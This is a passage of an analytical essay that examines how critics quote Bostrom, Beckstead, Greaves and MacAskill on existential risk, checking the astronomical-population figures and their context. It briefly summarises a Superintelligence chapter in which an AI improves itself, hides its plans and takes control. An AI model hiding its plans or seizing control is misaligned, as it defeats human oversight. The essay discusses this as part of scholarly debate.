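Balwit is right about the quotation. A reader who sees only the joke will think Bostrom is making light of billions of deaths, and the next sentence corrects that impression. In a footnote to that sentence, he asks how much worse an existential disaster would be than the death of 99% of humanity, and says the answer "requires a theory of value". He therefore leaves open the ranking that critics use the joke to illustrate. The paper treats AI as one of several technologies that could end or transform human life, but the joke is about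 nuclear war and disease.

### "Feel-good projects"

The third passage, from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is openly about priorities. After calculating the expected value of tiny reductions in existential risk, Bostrom concludes that anyone acting from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole" should let the goal of reducing this risk dominate their decisions. He then repeats maxipok but warns that it is not an absolute principle, because there are clearly other moral ends.

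In the sentence before the quotation, Bostrom says that the rule is a useful aid to setting priorities. He then writes that unrestricted altruism is too rare for us to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". His next claim is conditional. If increasing existential safety does many orders of magnitude more expected good than the alternatives, he writes, "we would do well to focus on this most efficient philanthropy".

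Bostrom is contrasting charity that makes the giver feel good with charity that does the most good. He makes this clearer in an earlier version of the remark, in the 2002 paper, where he explains that people who work on existential risk get less of a "feel-good dividend" because the goal is abstract and the risks don't yet cause anyone to suffer.

Bostrom doesn't say which projects he means, but hardly any charity could meet his standard. He makes the same comparison more politely in an interview with The Atlantic, which Hidden Truth News reposted as *Mankind is underestimating risk* (2012). He says that a very small reduction in the risk will tend to outweigh even "eliminating poverty or curing malaria", achievements that would be "tremendous under ordinary standards".

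Bostrom bases the ranking in the 2013 paper on the stated simplifying assumptions that the value of lives adds up and doesn't depend on when people live. He doesn't try to settle which moral theory is correct, and he later discusses other outlooks, such as the philosopher Robert Adams's view that we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. He says that many theories support reducing existential risk, but that the priority they give it may "vary substantially". Bostrom again treats AI as one danger among several, but lists "machine superintelligence" first among neglected areas that need more research.

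### What Bostrom recommends

Readers can test Torres's answer to Balwit by checking what Bostrom tells people to do in each text and whether the horror of lesser disasters affects his advice.

The 2009 paper gives little to test, because it surveys possible futures and contains no programme of action. The closest it comes is a passage on climate change. Bostrom cites an estimate that unchecked warming would reduce welfare as much as a permanent cut of 5% to 20% in consumption per person. He calls this "a huge harm" and says the forecasts might well justify a range of policies to limit warming. But he compares the loss with the growth of about 860% in world output per person during the twentieth century, and predicts that other influences on growth will completely swamp the economic effects of warming. The comparison makes the harm he acknowledges look small, which is the pattern Torres describes.

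In the 2002 paper, Bostrom recommends more research, international cooperation, asteroid tracking and better preparation for epidemics. He thinks spending more on epidemics would probably be worthwhile even without any existential risk. He calls peace an "obviously worthy" goal, but adds in a footnote that a million dollars spent on it would be "like a drop in the ocean", while the same sum could make a vast difference to research on existential risks. This is partly a point about where a small donation has the most effect, and even someone who thought war was the worst thing in the world could accept it. He also recommends getting superintelligence early, because it could help reduce other dangers.

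Bostrom's most alarming recommendation would allow states to attack a country first if it refused to regulate a nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere and all persuasion failed. Torres writes that he endorses such violence "to ensure that we create a posthuman civilization". But Bostrom's stated reason is to prevent "the destruction of humankind", in a case where everybody would otherwise probably die, so people who care only about those now alive could agree with him. He also says that the attackers should use no more force than they need and might pay compensation to the country's people, so lesser harms have some influence on his advice.

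The 2013 paper best supports Torres. Bostrom worries that any new money for research will go to "relatively minor risks" that are easier to study. He also describes work on global catastrophes with little or no existential risk as a possible "diversion". A nuclear war that left survivors could be such a catastrophe, and in 2009 he had suggested viewing catastrophes of that kind as unimaginably bad.

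In a footnote, Bostrom raises the idea that growing concern about existential risk should come with less worry about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist attack or natural disaster that kills a few thousand people. His reason is humane, since he wants to guard against governments that might exploit fear to expand their security services and restrict civil liberties.

Torres is therefore largely right that Bostrom bases his advice on the ranking and not on the phrase "unimaginably bad". But the phrase couldn't have guided his advice, because he applies it to both kinds of disaster, so it can't help anyone choose between them. A charity can spend all its money on malaria without thinking cancer is a mild disease. Similarly, Bostrom's recommendations show what he would fund first, but they are much weaker evidence of how he feels about the victims of a war.

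### Peter Singer's objection

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose writing on poverty helped inspire Effective Altruism, shares much of Bostrom's framework but objects to the 2013 passage. He isn't hostile to research on extinction risk. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thanks him for discussions, and Singer co-wrote *Preventing human extinction* (Beckstead, Singer and Wage, 2013), which considers how NASA might deflect an asteroid.

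Torres quotes a passage from *The Most Good You Can Do* in which Singer asks whether reducing existential risk should take priority over other causes. Singer quotes the "feel-good" sentence and the conditional one after it, and calls this "harsh language" to use about helping the global poor or reducing animal suffering. Torres cites Singer's comment to defend their reading of "small misstep", but Singer is discussing a different paper, in which Bostrom is much firmer about what people should fund.

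Part of Singer's disagreement is about how likely such disasters are. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI safety rather speculative long termism* (2019) quotes him as saying that the chances are "relatively small", and that it is hard to choose between acting on them and "a high probability that we can help concrete people". The article replies that the risk from AI is no longer small.

Singer (2021) moved closer to the critics in *The Hinge of History*, which Common Dreams (2021) republished in full. He credits Torres with pointing out that viewing today's problems through the lens of existential risk "can shrink those problems to almost nothing". He writes that this view can also supply a reason for doing almost anything to help humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. He recalls that Marx never contemplated a regime that would terrorise people in his name, but says he doesn't expect today's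 longtermists to accept atrocities.

Singer accepts that humanity's choices now might decide whether billions of stars are ever populated. He advises favouring ways of preventing extinction that also help people alive today or soon to be born. He also says that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve humanity's course as almost anything else. He offers no evidence for this, and it seems doubtful for a specific danger such as a badly designed AI, which schooling would affect only indirectly. But he shows that a utilitarian can take the cosmic future seriously and still reject Bostrom's order of priorities.

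### The posthuman element in the definition

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk is better evidence for the critics than any of these lines. He defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divides such outcomes into four classes, which he renamed and partly redefined in 2013.

| Class in 2002 | What happens | Nearest class in 2013 |
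|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Humanity becomes posthuman, but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realization |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value | Subsequent ruination |

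Suppose people end war and poverty, keep roughly today's technology, and live contentedly on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable. If they could never have become posthuman, this history is a crunch under Bostrom's definition, and so an existential disaster. The definition doesn't require anybody to be unhappy. Bostrom's own examples are mostly grimmer, such as the world of *Brave New World* or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but he also includes "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult.

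Bostrom writes that, by his definition, a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, and that without technology our chances of avoiding one would be "nil". He explains that we can estimate humanity's chance of success by subtracting the probabilities of all the disasters from one, and he calls the remainder the chance of creating "a posthuman world".

Maxipok depends on the same definition. An okay outcome is one that avoids all four classes of existential disaster, so the rule in the 2002 paper is to maximise the probability of a posthuman civilisation that goes reasonably well. Torres's definition in Truthdig, which refers to a posthuman utopia, is therefore close to what Bostrom wrote in 2002. However, "utopia" is an exaggeration, since an okay outcome can fall well short of perfection.

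Bostrom also says in the 2002 paper that many of "us" want "to have the chance of becoming posthumans". He reasons that if a desirable future must include most people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He leaves open whether to accept that condition.

A definition is a more deliberate choice than a joke, which may be careless, or a conclusion, which may follow from a theory that its author doesn't hold. Bostrom kept much of this definition in the 2013 paper, but replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", which means having close to the highest feasible levels of economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation must have easy access to these powers but doesn't have to use them all. He still says that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may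 itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

He also considers permanent stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction, and calls both "crushing". He defines a crushing harm as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The contented people in the example above suffer no such reduction compared with life today, only compared with the lives that they or their descendants might have had.

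Defenders can point to a more modest argument in the same paper, that humanity should keep its options open because it may be confused about what is valuable. Bostrom does not treat existential catastrophes as bad by definition. His argument is a good reason to object to a dictatorship that stops all progress for ever. It is less persuasive against a society that freely chooses to stop after careful thought, but the 2013 definition counts that choice as stagnation too.

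The posthuman element had a limited effect on Bostrom's priorities in 2002, when he thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and didn't want crunches to play "a dominant role in our thinking". It affects how he classifies an AI that lets people live, but not one that kills everyone, which is a bang. In a footnote, he imagines a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and discusses only which class of existential disaster this would be. Critics can fairly ask people who warn of existential risk from AI whether they would also count that case, even if the people held back lived happily.

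## Bostrom's very large numbers: 10^54 life-years and 10^58 digital lives

The 2013 paper with the remark about "feel-good projects" also contains the most extravagant calculation that critics quote. Bostrom values a reduction in existential risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" at a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people. He first makes a more modest calculation, which counts only people living on Earth.

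### One billionth of one billionth

For his modest estimate, Bostrom assumes Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustainably support at least a billion people. That gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He then imagines lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. Multiplying 10^16 lives by 10^-8 gives 10^8 lives, which matches his stated result, "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives".

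The cosmic version adds space settlement and digital minds. Bostrom's footnotes imply about 10^19 reachable stars. He assumes, as he did for the supercluster in 2003, that one star's energy can run 10^25 minds, and that stars last five billion years on average. The total is roughly 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct, so the expected number is 10^50 lives. A risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20, so it should be worth 10^30 lives.

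But a hundred billion times a billion is only 10^20, so the sentence that critics quote understates Bostrom's own case by a factor of ten billion. The same passage also wrongly equates 10^54 years of life with 10^71 computer operations. Bostrom seems to have multiplied the years by the brain's 10^17 operations per second without converting years into seconds. The answer should be about 3 × 10^78. Neither mistake affects his conclusion, but they do show how poorly people grasp numbers of this size, since an editor would surely have noticed a ten-billion-fold error in an estimate of malaria deaths.

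The table applies both reductions to three ways of counting lives. The last column gives the reduction in risk that would be worth as much as saving a billion people.

| Lives counted | Number | Value of a 10^-8 reduction, in lives | Value of a 10^-20 reduction, in lives | Reduction worth a billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 × 10^9 | 80 | 8 × 10^-11 | 12.5 percentage points |
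| Future people on Earth | 10^16 | 10^8 | 10^-4 | 10^-5 percentage points |
| Digital minds in space, at a 1% chance | 10^50 | 10^42 | 10^30 | 10^-39 percentage points |

Someone who counts only possible future people on Earth, leaving out other galaxies and conscious computers, already has a strong reason to put existential risk first. With 10^16 lives at stake, reducing the risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point is worth a billion lives. But 10^16 lives are too few to support the famous sentence, which is about a reduction of 10^-20. That reduction would be worth a ten-thousandth of one life, and a donor would do more good by buying a mosquito net. An effect that small outweighs everything else only if the cosmic figure is used.

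Even the Earth-only figure is generous. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, expects at least 10^14 lives if humanity never leaves Earth, based on 11 billion people per century for a million years. Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction is then worth one million lives instead of a hundred million. His calculation also works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years. Averting a single disaster this century still leaves later generations exposed to others. If every later century carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would last about a hundred more centuries on average, and a billion people per century would add up to 10^11 lives. Lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 would then be worth about a thousand lives.

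Bostrom's own paper contains a reason to distrust the cosmic version. He warns earlier in it that when scientists calculate an extremely small probability of disaster, the chance of a hidden flaw in their analysis may easily be larger than that probability. He uses this to argue that some risks are greater than they look, but it applies equally to a risk reduction of 10^-20, since nobody could tell whether a project lowered the risk by that amount or raised it.

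He comes close to admitting this in the paragraph that follows the calculation. He writes that "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion people would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", than for the direct benefit to them. In a footnote he acknowledges unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances, but he sets them aside.

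The tiny number in Bostrom's argument, one in a hundred billion billion, is the amount by which somebody's action changes the risk, not the total risk. On the paper's first page, he reports that estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among people who have examined the question, though he warns that they rely heavily on subjective judgement.

### The derivation of 10^58

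The larger figure, 10^58, comes from a box in the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book about advanced AI, *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter deals with "cognitive superpowers", abilities such as hacking, strategy and persuasion in which an AI might surpass the rest of civilisation combined. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 8*, the chapter first describes how an AI might improve itself, hide its plans and then take control. Bostrom next defines a threshold of ability above which a patient agent with no opponents and a good understanding of existential risks could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks the threshold is low and that human intelligence already exceeds it. The box on the cosmic endowment illustrates how much such an agent could gain.

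Bostrom begins with spacecraft that can build copies of themselves. Travelling at 99% of the speed of light, they could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range. If one star in ten had a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, there would be room for about 10^35 biological lives. Space habitats would increase that to perhaps 10^43.

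To count digital minds, Bostrom imagines surrounding each star with solar collectors. A star like the Sun gives out about 4 × 10^26 watts, and the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Computers working close to this limit could therefore perform roughly 10^47 operations per second for each star. Multiplying by 10^20 stars and by the 10^18 seconds for which a typical star shines gives 10^85 operations in all. He takes 10^18 operations per second as a typical estimate for running an emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain. A century lasts about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so a century-long emulated life needs about 10^27 operations after rounding, and 10^85 operations are enough for 10^58 such lives.

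The figure of 10^58 digital lives is a million times the number of lives in the previous year's paper. The difference comes from how the two numbers were derived.

| | 2013 paper | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable stars | about 10^19 | about 10^20 |
| Operations per second from one star | 10^42 | 10^47 |
| Time for which a star shines | 1.6 × 10^17 seconds | 10^18 seconds |
| Operations per second for one mind | 10^17 | 10^18 |
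| Lives of 100 years | about 10^52 | about 10^58 |

Most of the millionfold increase comes from the book's assumption about computers, which it takes to be a hundred thousand times more efficient than the earlier estimate did, and not from new astronomical findings. Bostrom regards both totals as lower bounds and says in the book that the true number is probably larger, but such a large change within a year suggests how speculative these figures are.

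Torres raises a more basic doubt in the interview with Menhard, pointing out that perhaps only biological tissue can produce consciousness. If so, the 10^58 digital lives would not be minds. But the 10^35 biological lives would remain, and the argument about priorities would still work with that smaller number.

Newberry points out that Bostrom's figure of 10^58 is an estimate of how many people could exist, not of how many will exist in expectation, a distinction that both critics and admirers of the figure can miss. Newberry's own estimate of the expected number, which he calls speculative, is about 10^30. Even a one-in-a-million chance of Bostrom's digital future would contribute 10^52 lives, so an expected total of 10^30 gives that future almost no probability. Two researchers who agreed about all the astronomy could still disagree about the expected number by twenty orders of magnitude,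 depending on how likely they thought the most extravagant scenario was.

The chapter's account of how an AI might gain power does not rely on the box. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group notes, disputes that account because he thinks a large gain in intelligence does not necessarily bring a correspondingly large gain in power. His objection does not depend on how many stars the universe contains.

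The box is better evidence of what Bostrom cares about than the line about "priority number one, two, three and four", because he doesn't attribute the box's view to utilitarians. He writes that we should count digital minds, and that at least 10^58 lives are at stake. He then imagines the happiness of each life as a teardrop of joy, with enough tears to refill the oceans every second for an immense time, and ends with a plea in his own voice: "It is really important that we make sure these truly are tears of joy." By itself, the last sentence asks only that future minds be happy if they exist, and people with many different moral views could accept that. But the passage as a whole presents those lives as what humanity stands to win or lose. Bostrom wrote the best-known early book on AI risk, and critics who want to show that he had cosmic hopes can quote this box in full.

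### How the figures travel

Torres has repeated these numbers in several articles and interviews, with some errors. The Current Affairs essay gives 10^54 as a number of conscious beings, but the figure is in years of life, so the essay overstates the population by a factor of a hundred. Truthdig correctly reports the book's figure of at least 10^58 digital people.

A third number, 10^45, is Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for digital lives in the Milky Way. Torres cites it correctly in the reply to Balwit, along with Bostrom's 10^58. In an interview with Kelly Hayes, host of Truthout's podcast "Movement Memos", Torres gives the Milky Way 10^54 digital people, then describes the number as "a one followed by 45 zeros". The number of zeros is right, so the exponent should be 45. Truthout calls the text a rush transcript, so someone other than Torres may have swapped the digits.

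Torres told Menhard that the future population could be 10^38 in the Virgo supercluster and 10^58 in the whole universe. The first figure is the number of people alive at one time, but the second is the total number who could ever live. On Bostrom's 2003 assumptions, the supercluster would have room for about 5 × 10^45 lives over five billion years. Comparing Torres's two figures therefore overstates the ratio of the universe's total to the supercluster's by a factor of about fifty million.

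None of these slips makes longtermism look worse than the correct number would, since 10^45 and 10^58 are both far larger than any population that has ever lived. Torres usually compares the figure with the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty, which is measured by health, education and living standards. In the example Torres gives Menhard, a longtermist affects 0.0001% of the 10^58 people, or 10^52 of them. Torres doesn't say how likely the longtermist is to succeed, but this hardly matters in a simple expected-value calculation, because even with a probability of 10^-42 the expected number of people affected would be ten billion. Once 10^58 enters the calculation, neither the strength of the evidence nor the number of people in poverty can change the answer, which is a better objection to the big numbers than any misplaced exponent.

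Torres thinks longtermists should be using infinity instead of these finite numbers. Some physicists have speculated that our descendants might escape the death of this universe by tunnelling into another, perhaps repeatedly, so there is some chance of an infinite future population. Any chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value, so the calculation could no longer rank a measure that reduces extinction risk by ten percentage points above one that reduces it by 10^-20. Torres says that no one seems to be addressing this problem. That isn't quite fair to Bostrom, whose 2013 footnote mentions infinite values and refers to two of his earlier papers, though he leaves the problem unsolved and continues with the finite sum.

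In Truthdig, Torres bases the claim that longtermists pioneered AI safety on the figure of 10^58. The dates don't fit that account well. The same article places the birth of longtermism in the early 2010s, and Bostrom published 10^58 in 2014. By then, Yudkowsky had already founded his institute, in 2000, and Bostrom had warned of a "badly programmed superintelligence" in 2002. Torres could reply that the hope for such a vast future existed before the term "longtermism", and the supercluster figures of 2003 would support that reply. But then the evidence about the field's origins has to come from texts of that earlier period.

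### Thought experiments and policy

Balwit's complaint that Torres reads philosophy papers as policy advice applies to these quotations too. In the post that Torres reprinted, she joked that people who read other philosophy this way would worry about letting philosophy professors near trolleys. She was alluding to the problem of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

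Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that Torres may dislike analytic ethics itself. Analytic ethicists discuss whether to lie to a Nazi at the door about the Jews in the basement, and whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire. Such cases help philosophers find where their principles and intuitions conflict. Brennan says that repugnant examples are not unique to effective altruists and rationalists.

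This defence suits some of the material that critics use, such as Yudkowsky's comparison between torturing one person and putting dust specks in the eyes of an unimaginable number of others, because nobody will ever face that choice. Bostrom's calculation is a different kind of argument. Someone who invents a trolley case stipulates the facts to isolate a principle. Bostrom starts with an explicitly simplified principle, but he then estimates the real age of stars and capacity of brains to compare things that people could fund.

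The 2013 paper supports Torres's reply to Balwit that the study of existential risk has "an integral activist component". Bostrom published it in the journal Global Policy, with a list of "Policy Implications" under the abstract. One is that a moral case can be made that reducing existential risk is "strictly more important than any other global public good". At the end, he says the concept can help altruistic people identify the actions with the highest expected value, and discusses how to mobilise support.

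In the same list, Bostrom recommends tracking asteroids, building up reserves so that more people would survive a disaster, improving humanity's ability to deal with later risks, and paying for research. None of this requires letting a billion people die to reduce existential risk by 10^-20. The calculation supports his ranking, but a government might accept these recommendations for ordinary reasons.

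Cosmic hopes appear in later writing about AI policy. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) write that policymakers should take special care not to squander a potential that includes better health, longer lives and the resources of space, which self-replicating spacecraft would make accessible. They want progress to come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. They say they are not arguing for any particular ethical theory, and look for policy changes that people with many different values could support. On AI safety, they give a separate reason for special care, which is that the risk of destruction, including human extinction, may not be very small. A policymaker could accept that reason without sharing their hopes about space.

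#### Getting off the crazy train

Brennan concedes more to Torres than the defence at first suggests. Studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Brennan writes that effective altruists and rationalists are unusual because they act on some of theirs, "and there, of course, comes the danger". Balwit's joke works because most people who write about trolley problems would never pull the switch, so it is less reassuring about a movement whose members change careers and give away money because of philosophical arguments.

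Brennan's main reply is that members of these communities stop well before the extreme conclusions. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following a line of reasoning when its implications become too strange. They don't want to commit genocide for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and Brennan thinks they are right, because a person who believed such a genocide was justified would be far more likely to be mistaken than right. Philosophers call arguments that appeal to a tiny chance of a vast reward "Pascal's mugging". According to Brennan, the philosophers Torres criticises generally regard these arguments as paradoxes to be solved, and Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have written a paper about the problem. Yudkowsky also rejects such reasoning.

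Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for where to stop following these arguments. Some people accept the argument about AI but deny that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Brennan says that everyone shifts uncomfortably and wants to change the subject when asked how they decided. Torres can reasonably object that discomfort is a weak safeguard, but the discomfort also means that a quotation from a philosophy paper is poor evidence of how far its readers follow the argument.

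Brennan also argues that no significant number of people have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will arrive in the next two centuries. People who worry about AI generally expect it soon. This is plausible, though Brennan cites no survey. It also doesn't fully answer Bostrom's calculation, because Brennan is talking about the probability of a catastrophe, while Bostrom's tiny number is how much an action reduces that probability. Someone could think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still expect their own work to barely change that chance.

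An example shows why this seldom leads to Pascal's mugging. Suppose that the danger is 10%, and that ten thousand researchers can together remove a tenth of it, or one percentage point. Each researcher then accounts on average for one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, which, multiplied by eight billion living people, comes to 8,000 lives. These figures are invented, and a sceptic may think the true ones are far lower. They show only that a contribution can be very small without being anywhere near 10^-20, and that a researcher who believes something like them doesn't need the 10^58 figure to justify the work. That figure matters for someone who thinks their effect is so small that no living person can expect to benefit from it.

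Brennan goes too far in claiming that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it", as Brennan's own example shows. Toby Ord, another longtermist philosopher, puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Given that estimate, Brennan says, a non-longtermist should perhaps care somewhat more about the climate than most people do, whereas a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. The two accept the same probability but reach very different conclusions because they differ on how many lives to count. Longtermists don't campaign for the ban, according to Brennan, because they believe other threats are more likely to cause extinction.

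Brennan's evidence about behaviour is more persuasive. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, supports charities for people alive now as well as work on the far future. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs. Even someone who thought the far future overwhelmingly important might run out of good ways to influence it, and would then do better to help people who already exist. This behaviour would make no sense if the organisations applied the 2013 calculation literally, because any remaining project that lowered existential risk by 10^-20 would rank above every malaria charity.

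Brennan then turns the accusation of sacrificing people for a utopia against Torres, who has called for society "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". For most of human history, only about half of children reached the age of 15, compared with 96% today. Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies and people on ventilators if technology stopped advancing or people stopped trying to control nature. This is a serious objection to Torres's politics, but it is irrelevant to whether Bostrom's numbers influenced AI safety, and a critic who likes economic growth could ask the same questions about 10^58 that Torres does.

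Torres, a former "true believer" who gave talks at Bostrom's institute, writes in Truthdig that longtermism could be used to justify extreme actions "if taken literally". They told Menhard that it would take only one committed person in the right situation, so their argument doesn't require most longtermists to take the arithmetic literally. Utopian movements have produced such people before. But the argument is about a possible future fanatic, and it gives no reason to think that a typical safety researcher is working for the sake of 10^58 digital lives.

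## Beckstead, Greaves and MacAskill: longtermist philosophy quoted against AI safety

Academic philosophers took up Bostrom's case for the far future and tried to strengthen it. One of the first was Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw grants for research on existential risk. In his Rutgers doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) starts from the claim that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. If so, he argues, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some things people could do now would change how that future goes, and making it even one millionth better would be enough to matter. He concludes that, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing whatever is best for the path along which our descendants develop. He counts any valuable successors as descendants, human or not.

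The argument rests on four assumptions about value. A period of history with good lives in it is better than a period in which nothing of value happens. Each period adds its value independently of the others, and that value doesn't depend on when the period occurs. An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. Someone who accepts all four can add up the value of the centuries, so that ten thousand good ones are worth about ten thousand times as much as one. Total utilitarians accept these assumptions, but so can people with other ideas about what makes a century good.

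Beckstead says he doesn't have "great confidence" in his thesis and that his support for it is highly speculative. The simplest assumptions that support the thesis also imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, beats any chance of a finitely good one. He has no solution, and recommends that people go on using their inconsistent principles "tastefully". He also uses words like "important" only for good and bad consequences for the world as a whole, leaving aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice.

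### The passage about rich and poor countries

The passage that critics quote is on page 11, in a part of the introduction about the practical significance of the argument. Just before it, Beckstead distinguishes broad ways of shaping the far future, such as improving education, from targeted ones, such as trying to stop an asteroid. The broad approach relies on "ripple effects", the indirect consequences that spread from person to person and might continue for centuries. Beckstead says nobody currently knows how much the ripple effects of ordinary good deeds affect the far future, or how positive they are.

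He then considers what would follow if the best approaches were broad. People would need to look for causes with large ripple effects, and might reach some surprising conclusions. For example, he now considers factory farming much less important, compared with other problems, than he used to, because he thinks reducing that suffering does little to shape the far future. He also suggests that saving lives in poor countries may have smaller ripple effects than saving and improving lives in rich ones, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He says the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, but he now finds it "more plausible" that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country.

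Beckstead is speaking for himself here, unlike Bostrom in the sentence about standard utilitarians. The view is tentative, but it is his.

The comparison of lives in different countries has little to do with AI safety. Beckstead next considers whether the best approaches are targeted, and only then asks which existential risks are most significant and how to prepare for them. A donor who funded AI safety because of his thesis would be taking the targeted approach and would not need to compare lives in different countries.

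### The dispute over the passage

Current Affairs prints the passage in full, including "other things being equal". Torres takes the passage to mean that we should care more about people in rich countries, and objects that many poor countries are poor because of colonialism and exploitation. Torres adds that this implication supports what the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy. Ansley uses the term for a system in which white people hold most of the power and wealth, not only for deliberate racism.

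Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, quotes Beckstead less carefully, leaving out the sentence about ordinary humanitarian standards without marking the gap. Kessler introduces the shortened passage as an example of longtermists calculating the value of a poor person as "radically less". The missing sentence helps show that Beckstead is comparing the effects of saving people, not their worth.

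Balwit made the same point in the reply that Torres reprinted. She wrote that Beckstead gives all lives the same intrinsic value, and thinks only that someone in a rich country may be better placed to prevent a catastrophe or invent something useful. She added that all else is not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. She complained that Torres had taken three sentences from a 198-page thesis (Current Affairs in fact quotes five), and argued that Toby Ord, whose praise of the thesis Torres had cited, might have been praising any of the other 197 pages.

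Balwit also described what Beckstead did while writing it. He joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, when it dealt only with global poverty. He founded its first group in the United States and gave thousands of dollars to anti-poverty work from a student income of about $20,000 a year. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview for Yudkowsky's institute, adds that Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and had worked for GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities.

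Torres answers that the length of the thesis is no defence. If a book claimed in passing that Jewish space lasers had started California's wildfires, people would question anyone who called it the best book ever. Torres is glad that Beckstead gave to the poor, but says that the criticism was aimed at the argument, and that someone can accept an argument with racist conclusions without acting on it. Torres also denies ever having said that Beckstead thought rich people had more intrinsic worth. The objection is that a theory has "gone seriously wrong" if it implies, even "in theory", that we should care more about people in rich countries. Torres adds that a theory that required killing babies would be just as mistaken even if practical considerations always prevented the killing.

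Torres is right that "other things being equal" offers limited protection. If saving a life costs $4,000 in a malarial region and $1 million in a rich country, a donor should still choose the malarial region unless the life in the rich country matters 250 times as much. Beckstead doesn't quantify "substantially", and someone who believes that ripple effects can far exceed the direct benefits of saving a life can't rule out a factor of 250 without evidence.

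But Torres goes too far in saying that the claim about rich countries "follows directly from his argument". That claim also requires the premise that more innovation and productivity in rich countries would make the far future better. Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development from changing its direction, and innovation might only speed it up, or even do harm. In the same reply, Torres says that people in the Global North are almost entirely responsible for the rise in extinction risk over the past two centuries. If that is true, the ripple effects of saving lives in rich countries could well be negative, and a longtermist could reject this example while accepting the rest of Beckstead's thesis.

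The problem also arises for people who don't care about the distant future. Anyone who counts indirect effects may have to prefer saving the more productive of two people, even if the world will end in fifty years. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a medical version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper first issued in September 2019. Many ethicists hold that doctors should not prioritize patients for having a more useful role in society. Greaves and MacAskill think the reasons are specific to medicine, such as patients' trust in their doctors and the danger that a public health service would express "odious views" about the worth of citizens. They think no comparable reasons apply when a philanthropist decides what to fund. But a large foundation that chose to save lives in rich countries because the people there were more productive would express much the same view of people's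 worth, which is close to what Torres objects to.

### What strong longtermism asks people to ignore

Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that, when evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They added that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". Torres quotes both sentences in Current Affairs and applies them to climate change, which will do much of its harm in that period.

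The proposal is a shortcut for finding the best option. If the best projects overall are always among the best for the far future, a donor can make a shortlist by looking only at the far future. The words "in the first instance" and "often" limit the claim, though "tie-breakers" still gives very little weight to people now alive. Torres's application of the passage to the climate is less fair. The same version of the paper says climate change might affect civilisation indefinitely, through slower growth, a smaller sustainable population or the loss of species and coral reefs. It suggests a philanthropist could support the Clean Air Task Force or research on clean energy.

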